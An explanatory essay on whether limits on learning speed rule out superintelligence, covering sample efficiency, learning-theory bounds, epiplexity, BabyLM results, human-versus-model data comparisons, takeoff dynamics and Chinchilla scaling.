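# Whether limits on learning speed rule out superintelligence, and what they imply for timelines

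## What does it mean to say that learning speed is bounded?

In debates about AI, superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual reference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains that the breadth of his definition matters, because it excludes a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses nearly the same standard. No such system exists yet.

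Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it learned or how much data it needed. Present AI systems learn from far more data than any person takes in, and every learner, human or machine, presumably needs some minimum of data, computation and time to become good at anything. Does that minimum rule out superintelligence, or does it only affect how and when someone could build it?

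### Speed per what?

Learning speed is how much competence a learner gains per unit of data, computation (the amount of arithmetic the learner performs), or calendar time. The term means little unless the unit is specified, because a learner can easily be fast by one measure and slow by another.

Two people set out to learn Spanish. One moves to Madrid, hears Spanish twelve hours a day, and can get by after three months and roughly 1,100 hours of Spanish. The other takes a two-hour class every week and can get by after five years and about 500 hours. The first learner is twenty times faster in calendar time but about half as fast per hour of Spanish heard.

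AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows the same pattern at a larger scale. It learned very fast in calendar time but very slowly per game. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an overview from the AI news outlet Transformer, it mastered chess in four hours. In that time it played more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. An amateur who plays two games every evening for ten years gets through about 7,300.

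Computation is the unit of learning speed that people most often forget. Two learners with the same data can do different amounts of computation on it, as when one reads it once and the other rereads it and tests competing explanations against each other. That extra computation takes time. In the discussion under *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, one commenter says that researchers keep proposing methods for training neural networks that should, in theory, reach a good solution in fewer steps. He says almost none of them shortens training, because the extra arithmetic in each step outweighs the savings from taking fewer steps.

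Using more of one resource can also reduce the need for another. A company with more chips can often finish the same computation sooner. AlphaZero in effect turned computation into data, since every game it played was a new example to learn from. Researchers call a learner *sample-efficient* if it needs little data to reach a given competence, however much time or computation it uses. Most complaints that AI learns slowly are about sample efficiency, so citing AlphaZero's four hours doesn't answer them, because that figure measures time rather than data.

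### How a current language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (called parameters) that together turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. It is trained in two main stages, and a kind of learning also happens while it is in use.

The long stage is pre-training. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have been slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in grammar, geography or arithmetic. The network learns them to the extent that they improve its predictions.

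Even when a network's parameters start out random, its structure makes it readier to learn some things than others. This readiness, which exists before the network has seen any data, is its *inductive bias*. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, which examine a picture through a small sliding window. Because of this design, they don't need thousands of photographs to learn that a cat moved a few pixels to the left is still a cat. In the essay's extreme case, a network's random starting values happen, by impossible luck, to equal those of a fully trained model. The network would know everything the trained model knows without having learned any of it, and all of that knowledge would count as inductive bias. The line between what a learner starts with and what it learns is a matter of convention, and comparisons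 between people and machines depend on where one draws it.

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, many times. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), describes this as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computation to find good answers, then train the model on them much as they trained it on internet text. Reinforcement learning is therefore one source of *synthetic data*, which is training data that AI systems or simulations produce. In one common method, the model tries each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

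If the model never finds a correct answer, the procedure has nothing to reward, so developers also buy large quantities of worked examples from human experts, Patel says. The same problem helps explain why earlier reinforcement learning, which started from nothing, produced brilliant players of single games and little else. Researchers had to tune those systems to each problem, and mastering one task didn't make the next any quicker to learn. Pre-training supplies general knowledge on which trial and error can build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, credit the combination of self-generated attempts and automatic checking with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

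The remaining kind is *in-context learning*. A model given the manual for an unfamiliar program in its input can often use the program, although none of its parameters has changed. It loses what it learned when the input is removed. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, rates in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though with big weaknesses. A system capable of *continual learning* would keep learning while in use and retain what it learned, which is closer to what a new employee does in the first months of a job.

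The *learning algorithm*, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, is distinct from the trained network it produces. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same algorithm can train a new network to master Go.

### Two opposite intuitions

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* was a reply to two camps that rarely argue with each other. One camp points out that a language model needs far more text than a child hears, and concludes that neural networks can't lead to real intelligence. They feel that something that needs so many examples doesn't understand anything. The other camp imagines a mind so powerful that it could infer nearly everything from almost no data. In the best-known version, it derives general relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple.

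The essayist thinks that both camps misjudge what learning looks like. In the essayist's view, what we call intelligence consists largely of patterns the system has already stored and can reuse. Even a bright child must spend time memorising the multiplication table, or learning something that does the same job, before multiplying long numbers. The essayist traces the second camp's mistake to treating intelligence as pure learning ability and knowledge as something separate that is added later, which lets people imagine a superintelligence that starts out knowing nothing and learns everything almost instantly.

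This also explains why the first camp's inference fails. If a system's ability comes mostly from stored, reusable knowledge, then how efficiently it acquired that knowledge is weak evidence of how capable the finished system is. The sceptics' view is more defensible if intelligence is defined as sample efficiency, which Patel notes is one definition of it. By that definition, a system that has read everything but learns slowly is less intelligent than a teenager, whatever the system can do.

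### The argument, and where people dispute it

Stripped down, the argument under examination has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Learning speed has a limit. A learner that starts with little knowledge needs some minimum of data, computation and time to reach a given competence. *(Few dispute that a minimum exists. How high it lies is very much in dispute.)*
2. A limit on the speed of learning is not a limit on the level a learner finally reaches. *(Widely accepted as a point of logic, disputed in its application.)*
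3. So superintelligence remains possible, but it cannot arrive at once. *(Both sides can accept this. They disagree about how long "not at once" is.)*

The case for premise 1 is close to a proof by definition. Suppose that learning something from scratch takes a minimum number of steps, and a brilliant learner claims to have skipped a few. Either it already knew something that let it skip them, so it didn't start from scratch, or the steps weren't necessary and the minimum was lower than we thought. This argument holds whatever the minimum is, so it doesn't establish how many steps are needed. The essayist concedes as much when a commenter asks what "slow" is measured against.

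One commenter grants that limits exist but guesses that they are surprisingly high compared with how fast humans and other animals learn. Processors also have theoretical limits on how fast they can multiply, he notes, yet he would expect a ZX81, a cheap home computer of the early 1980s, to multiply faster than the whole of human civilisation. Another points to AlphaZero, which rediscovered centuries of chess theory in an afternoon and seemed to him neither slow nor narrow. A third replies that AlphaZero could do this because it generated huge amounts of very good data for itself, and proposes the weaker thesis that a learner can rarely avoid needing either a lot of good data or a lot of computation. This weaker version seems right to me because it is consistent with the chess example, and it shows why every claim about learning speed has to state its unit.

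Premise 2 is logically true, since a slow walker can cover any distance given enough time. Applying it to AI requires two more assumptions, and the serious disagreements are about those.

A finished system may still need to learn quickly to count as superintelligent. Some cognitive tasks consist of learning something new from few examples, such as picking up an unfamiliar job or making sense of the first odd results in a new science. A system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks has to be good at these as well. If training can't have prepared it for them, it needs sample efficiency when it is used, however much its training required. A slow learner might therefore become superhuman at a very long list of tasks and still not meet the definition of superintelligence.

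The other assumption is that a slow learner will not run out of data. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks, the data an AI system would need for practice does not exist in any form, so better sample efficiency would not help. In his view, such data comes only from putting AI to work in the world, which takes years. Forethought replies that AI systems doing AI research could find much more efficient ways of learning, after which a few months of ordinary human-style experience would be enough.

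Reed says explicitly that he does not think superintelligence is impossible, but he expects it to arrive later than is commonly forecast and in a different form. Transformer's overview likewise describes the whole controversy as much more about when superintelligence will arrive than whether it will. One side expects AI to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the other thinks it could take five years, twenty, or longer.

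### Timelines and takeoff speed

*Timelines* are forecasts of when a given AI capability will arrive, while *takeoff speed* is how fast capabilities rise once AI does most AI research. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2045 and reach superintelligence six months later has long timelines and a fast takeoff. It is also possible to have short timelines for the first milestone and expect a slow takeoff, for example if AI takes over the research in 2028 but needs another fifteen years to reach superintelligence. A shortage of data can delay both milestones if it occurs before AI can do the research, or slow the takeoff if it occurs afterwards.

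Forecasters also need to specify which milestone they are predicting, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasts from November 2026. In the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that in 2027 at somewhat under half. Neither forecast is for superintelligence, which on most accounts comes later, after a takeoff of disputed length.

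The fastest takeoff scenarios in the literature involve a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software and makes AI progress accelerate in a self-sustaining way, while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Each system does more and better research than the last, so it produces its successor sooner.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades out depends on how fast the research workforce grows compared with the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists' models express this comparison as a *returns parameter*, r. In the version Chan and colleagues use, progress fades out if r is below 1, continues at a constant pace if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Each model defines r slightly differently, so a value from one needs checking before it is used in another.

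Chan and colleagues also list what might hold the loop back even with a favourable r: tasks that resist automation, too little training data, too little computation for experiments, and processes that simply take time. The last three are the three units of learning speed, applied to a whole research programme. The *generation time* is the calendar time taken by one cycle, in which an AI system helps to produce its improved successor. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, and as long as every cycle includes one, the cycle can't be shorter than the run, however brilliant the researchers are.

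## What limits how much can be learned from given data?

The most famous claim about how little data a learner might need comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, people receive a picture from another universe through the flickering of the stars, at one bit per second. The picture contains about four million bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. The next one follows ten years later. The people, whose average IQ is 140 on our scale, spend the decades between pictures thinking. By the third picture they have a theory of the other universe's physics that later pictures barely change.

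Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the data he had. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's mechanics higher. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

### Three frames of an apple

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the passage, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal grants that the first few frames would teach an ideal observer a lot. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly are enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and a few more suggest that it falls with constant acceleration. Later frames add much less, and the twenty-first adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

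Constant acceleration is much less general than Newton's law, by which all masses attract one another. The attraction between two apples is too weak to see as they fall side by side, so their fall looks like evidence against the law. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, titotal puts the attraction at about two trillionths of a newton, which is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In a vacuum, it would move each apple by roughly a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure for the distance is about a tenth of this, because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

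The observer would also have simpler explanations. Perhaps the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground pulls equally on everything, or things just fall. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture some 10^25 times heavier than the apple. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A film of an apple contains no such measurement. It also lacks the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton, which was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

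Then titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An observer who became confident of general relativity on seeing them would be wrong about the world that produced them.

Defenders reply that the passage describes a theoretical possibility, not a machine anyone could build. One commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* had always read it as describing what a computer with unlimited power might do, and pointed out that in the story itself the feat takes a whole civilisation decades. Yudkowsky's text partly supports this reading, since he goes on to say that he would bet, at modest odds, against even a superintelligence coming close to using its sensory data efficiently.

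By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after seeing some data equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more probable one theory makes the data than the other does. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same three webcam frames down to the pixel, so the multiplier is 1 and the frames can't shift the odds between them. Whether general relativity counts as "under consideration" therefore depends on how plausible the observer found it before the film began, which is a matter of inductive bias rather than data. An ideal observer who starts with every possible theory on the list has general relativity there before the first frame, so the claim is trivially true. For a system that somebody has to build, the claim is incomplete without an explanation of where the list came from. In the story, it comes from a civilisation that already has its own physics and mathematics.

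### How far evidence can narrow the choice

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what can be learned, because one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one object among about a million, and singling out one rule among 2^1000 equally likely ones takes at least 1,000 answers. He complains that people hear "bounded" and picture a bound of some familiar size. He notes that the power of a supernova is also bounded, yet far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

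If the data don't contain the information, no amount of thought will supply it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by OMN, gives the example of someone who says that they have three siblings, of whom the first is male and the second female. Nobody can work out the third sibling's sex from that.

Learning theory also has a result on how many examples are always enough. Imagine a program that must learn to recognise spam. It has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is right. It sees m emails, picked at random and correctly labelled, and adopts any rule on the list that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it misjudges more than a fraction ε of emails. A bad rule gets a random email right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits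 everything is below |H|e^(−εm). To bring that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. Say the list holds every rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, so that |H| = 2^1000, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a rule that is right on 99% of emails, with 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01), the formula gives 100 × (693.1 + 4.6), or about 69,800 emails. The length of the list matters only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of candidate rules costs just 69 more emails.

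A learner often needs far fewer examples than even this, because the formula has to hold for the worst possible list of rules. Suppose that each email has a score and that every rule on the list is a cut-off, which marks an email as spam if it scores at least that much. The list can still have 2^1000 entries, but a learner that sets its cut-off at the lowest-scoring spam it has seen needs only about 460 examples for the same accuracy and confidence. If it can also choose which emails to ask about, and knows how the scores are spread, it can halve the uncertain range with each question and needs only seven. Here, inductive bias reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 150, and choosing the questions reduces it by a further factor of about 65. titotal makes much the same point about Cavendish, that a well-chosen experiment can reveal more than any amount of footage.

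The *no-free-lunch theorems* cover the case of a learner with no inductive bias. If each email is described by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible emails. After a learner has seen 1,000 of them with their labels, about 16.8 million labellings of the remaining 24 still fit the data. Any given unseen email is spam in exactly half of these labellings. If every labelling is equally likely, no learner can do better than a coin toss on the unseen emails.

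These theorems prove that learning is impossible without inductive bias. They don't prove that general intelligence is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. The theorems give equal weight to every conceivable world, and in nearly all of those worlds the labels are noise. Our world has regularities, and a learner whose biases suit them can do far better than one whose biases don't. The theorems also apply to people as much as to machines, so if they ruled out superintelligence, they would also rule out human physicists.

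### The best possible predictor

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner with a bias towards simplicity and almost no other restriction. It treats every computer program as a possible source of its data. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. After each new bit of data, the learner discards the programs that predicted something else and predicts the next bit by averaging the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weight.

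If a program of K bits can compute the true probability of each next bit, the squared differences between the learner's predicted probabilities and the true ones have an expected sum of at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K, however long the data go on. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 347, so on average the learner's predictions are off by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times.

Yudkowsky's webcam example is based on this ideal. Three frames from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits. If a full account of the apple, the camera and the physics took a million bits (an invented figure), the predictor's average error would be fairly small by the end of the third frame. But it could achieve that with a crude theory in which things simply fall, so good predictions of pixels don't guarantee that it has found the right physics.

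Nobody can build this predictor. To weigh the programs' predictions, it would have to know which programs will eventually produce another bit and which will run forever without producing one, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Running more programs for longer gets closer to the answer, but there is no way to know how much is still missing. The ideal is also a little arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number could matter a good deal when the data are three frames of an apple.

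### What a learner can afford to compute

Having enough data doesn't guarantee being able to use them, and the gap can be enormous. In one puzzle, a panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp. Somebody has secretly chosen some of the switches, and the lamp lights whenever an odd number of the chosen ones are on. Each example shows a random setting of the switches and whether the lamp is lit. A little over 1,000 examples are enough to identify the chosen switches, and a laptop can do it in about a second because the examples form a system of simple equations.

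If the lamp gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the problem becomes what computer scientists call *learning parity with noise*. Each example still carries about half a bit of information, so in principle a little over 2,000 examples are almost certain to determine the secret. But a few false equations make the algebra fail, and there are 2^1000 possible sets of switches, which is too many to try. The best known methods are faster than trying every set, but still far too slow at this size. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, but cryptographers are confident enough to build codes on that assumption.

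Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn the difference between what data contain and what a learner can extract into something measurable. Fix a computation budget T. Among all programs P that run within that budget, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict about the data X. The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The other term is randomness, as far as that learner can tell.

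Both numbers depend on the learner's computing budget. A good encryption program can stretch a short key into a very long string of digits that looks like noise to anyone without the key. An observer with unlimited computation would see that the string contains no more information than the key. Assuming, as cryptographers do, that such programs exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner with a feasible budget the string is nearly all randomness, with almost no structure to learn.

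They then measured the effect on language models, using rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under one rule, they soon predicted perfectly and there was little to learn. Under another, called rule 30, they made no progress. Under a third, rule 54, they improved slowly but steadily and learned a great deal of structure. The rules are about equally short, and the models had the same amount of data for each. In a further test, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells. The models reached the best attainable predictions, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if they were trying every possibility.

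What a network learns from data also depends on how the data is presented. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games written in two ways. When the final position came before the moves, the games were harder to predict, but the networks learned more structure and later judged positions more accurately.

More computation usually extracts more structure from the same natural data, up to a point. For data on which networks improve along the usual scaling curves, Finzi and colleagues derive a ceiling proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and β is a constant for how fast errors fall as data grow. If β were 0.3, ten times the data would raise the ceiling fivefold. The constants come from present-day neural networks, so a better learning algorithm could have a different ceiling. In a small-scale comparison of different kinds of data, text had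 the most structure, while the networks could find no pattern in over 99% of the information in a set of images, largely the exact values of pixels. The same is probably true of most of a webcam's 22 million bits.

Epiplexity also explains why synthetic data can be useful for training, despite a common argument that it's worthless. The argument relies on a theorem from classical information theory, which says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. The theorem is correct, but it treats everything that an observer with unlimited computation could work out as already known. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning procedure are both short to write down, but the strategies that come out of them fill megabytes and took thousands of hours of processor time to find. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets. A risk model can learn from a simulator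 of financial crises because it receives only the simulated crises and has to find the pattern in them. If it also receives the simulator's code, there may be little left to learn. Simulation still can't reveal facts that the existing data leaves open, such as the sex of the third sibling.

### Does learning have to go step by step?

OMN's case for a speed limit starts from the same gap between having the information and working out the answer. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* grants, for the sake of argument, that a few pictures of an apple contain enough information to find gravity, but OMN still doubts that any superintelligence would find it. OMN compares this to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities on a map. The map contains all the information needed, but OMN says that finding an exact solution for a couple of hundred cities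 would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

That is true of trying every route, but there are better methods. Specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, and for millions of cities they find routes that are very probably within 2–3% of the shortest. No known method is fast on every possible map. The example therefore shows that the worst cases are hard, but not that the physical world is one of them. OMN itself calls the comparison "somewhat dis-analogous", since nobody can state "discover gravity" as a precise problem or say how little data it would take. A footnote in OMN allows that the work might grow only in proportion to the data, though probably with a large constant.

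The argument depends on the order in which things can be learned. For example, nobody learns to exponentiate before learning to multiply. At any stage of training, there is a limit to how much the system can learn next, and OMN thinks that early on this is far less than the data would allow. Mathematics is the clearest example because it needs no data. Everything provable already follows from the axioms, but OMN would still bet that there is a hard limit to how fast any mind could reach certain theorems.

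One commenter objected that a machine with a large memory needn't settle on one theory at a time, as scientists tend to do. It could hold millions of hypotheses and weight them by probability. Long before it had a coherent theory of gravity, it could expect objects to fall and act sensibly on that expectation. OMN replied that generating those hypotheses also takes computation. Programs mastered Go by considering fewer and better sequences of moves, which they could identify only because they had already learned from a huge number of games.

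OMN doesn't define "fast", so the argument is compatible with very different speeds. Suppose that learning physics from nothing takes a billion steps, each depending on the one before. A learner could obey the limit and finish in 32 years at one step per second, or in 17 minutes at one step per microsecond.

A learner can also sometimes skip steps. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, probably because it had learned how shapes in the pattern travel and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model did better, and its program was much simpler. The direct model's success fits OMN's view that a system skips steps by reusing knowledge. It also suggests that the number of steps human scientists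 took is a poor guide to the fewest steps needed.

### How close are people to the limit?

None of these results includes a figure for human performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, comes closest to asking how humans compare. He scores an agent by how well it can be expected to achieve goals across all environments, giving simple ones more weight. The best possible agent on this scale is one he calls AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's predictor from predicting to acting. Intelligence in this sense therefore has a maximum, but AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach it.

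How far people are from the best possible performance depends on the task. Hutter points out that no intelligence could improve on the perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, which most people learn as children. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every game to the end is beyond any computer we could build. Programs passed the best humans long ago without it. Across the whole range of tasks, Hutter doubts that people are close to optimal at achieving their goals and sees no good argument that they are, but he can't rule it out.

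On some learning problems, such as the lamp that never gives a wrong answer, people are certainly nowhere near the limit. A laptop solves that problem in about a second, and nobody could solve it by looking at examples. However, evolution prepared us for speech and faces, not for lamps like that. OMN wouldn't be surprised to learn that people are about as sample-efficient as any learner can be, or that they aren't. OMN reasons that evolution selected strongly against waste, so our sample efficiency is probably at least a local optimum, which small changes wouldn't improve.

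Even a locally optimal brain is limited by what a brain can compute. Extra computation usually extracts more structure from the same data, so a learner with far more computation might learn more from a human childhood than a human does. This is a reason to expect that better learning than ours is possible, but it is far from proof. Nobody has measured how much structure is left in the speech a child hears once the child has learned from it.

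## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

The gap between people and present AI systems is easier to estimate than the gap between people and the best possible learner, though the estimate depends heavily on what one counts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He puts the difference at nearly a million-fold.

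Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for people is reasonable. Someone awake 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by age 18. At 2,000 words an hour, that is 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times Patel's figure, and 200 trillion is a million times as much, so "close to a million" holds only at the top of his range.

Counts for young children vary more. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, assumes a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which gives 105 million words by age four. The essay calls this far too high and suggests the true number is at least 10 to 100 times lower. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a figure of about 50 million words by age five.

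Patel makes a similar comparison for driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. He says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience before the first lesson. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so his ratio implies at least 90 million to 900 million hours of driving, though he gives no figure for either company. Counting only the 20 hours of practice would make the ratio nearly 5,000 times larger, so the ratio depends heavily on whether a childhood of running, cycling and sitting in the back seat counts as training for driving.

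These ratios don't cleanly measure sample efficiency, because people and models end up with very different abilities. A leading model can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and nobody learns all that from 200 million tokens. Developers also use more text than they need. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's website, frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of the training computation. Companies do this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

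### Giving machines a child's share of words

A fairer test is to give a machine about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes as closer to what a person encounters in the first 13 years of life. A harder track allows only 10 million words.

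The most common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. Studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five.

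On this test, the gap is far smaller than 100,000-fold. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models do about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. The Llama model must have used most of those tokens to learn things this test doesn't measure.

The small models do much worse on some of the constructions that linguists argue about. They barely beat guessing at telling correctly formed questions from incorrect ones, and going from 10 million words to 50 million doesn't help. The comparison also makes the models look more data-efficient than they are. A child hears each sentence once, whereas the models usually go through their text several times, and the early rounds of the competition didn't limit the number of passes. In addition, a third of the training text for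 the model that scored 86% came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model.

In-context learning is the most sample-efficient learning that language models do, but they need a lot of data to acquire the ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that networks develop the mechanisms for it only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood.

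### Did evolution do the training?

A baby starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a neural network usually starts with random parameters. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, and a comparison of how much data each needs should include it.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but the correct figure is smaller, which helps his argument. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, for a total of about 0.75 gigabytes. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, over a thousand times more, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. *AI Learning Efficiency* adds that genes don't vary with the language people speak, so any linguistic knowledge in them would have to suit every language.

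Evolution therefore can't have handed down anything like a trained network's parameters. It could still have produced a very good learner, because an inductive bias can save a great deal of data while taking very little information to specify. The sliding window of a convolutional network, for example, takes only a few lines of code. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the brain's connections learn the rest within a lifetime.

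The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children inherit something more specific, namely constraints on what a grammar can be. He reasoned that what a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably settle on the right one. Some researchers say that language models have refuted him by learning grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models did so only with far more text than a person encounters. But the small models' failures don't show that Chomsky was right.

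If evolution did give people better biases, that would explain the gap, but an AI system without them would still need more data. Patel's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that pre-training on trillions of tokens should have made up for whatever evolution gave people, so models should then need little data to learn further skills. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill. In-context learning is a partial exception, but the model doesn't retain what it learns that way.

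### Counting what people see and hear

People also learn from their senses. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would lower the ratio to between 100 and 10,000.

The number of tokens in a glance at a kitchen depends largely on how we choose to count them, though. Suppose the senses deliver a million bits a second, a rough figure sometimes used in these debates. An 18-year-old has then received about 4 × 10^14 bits while awake. That is slightly more than the 3.2 × 10^14 bits in 20 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, so by this measure there is no gap. But the raw count of bits surely exaggerates how much a child has to learn from, because one second in a kitchen looks much like the next, and Finzi and colleagues' networks could make no use of most of the detail in images.

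Patel's main reply is that blind and deaf people miss much of this data and are as generally intelligent as anyone else. He cites no study for this. A blind child still hears, touches and moves about, and a deaf child still sees, so their success shows only that neither sight nor hearing is essential by itself, not that a mind could do without all the senses. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, is better evidence for his view, though she still had touch and learned language through it.

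He also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That may be true of some, but a child whose family signs fluently gets a full language from birth. Deaf children without an accessible language in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar, so how much language children get does seem to matter.

Attempts to give machines some of the same help have not gone well so far. BabyLM has a track in which half the words come with pictures. In Charpentier and colleagues' results, the best model in that track scored 56 on the language tests, while the best text-only model trained on the same number of words scored 63. The researchers suspect that the track's design is partly to blame. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a parent who points at a dog while saying "dog".

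### Would a brain-sized model close the gap?

Larger networks learn more from the same text, and the brain is larger than any of them, with about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its cells). Patel guesses that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, a model twenty times larger might learn as efficiently as a person.

There is a formula for checking this. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted the results with

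L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model the team built with its help. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the error is lowest when a 1% increase in N would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in D, which happens when

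α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At that point the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. Now let the number of parameters go to infinity. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without making the total error any worse. Since the data term shrinks as D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

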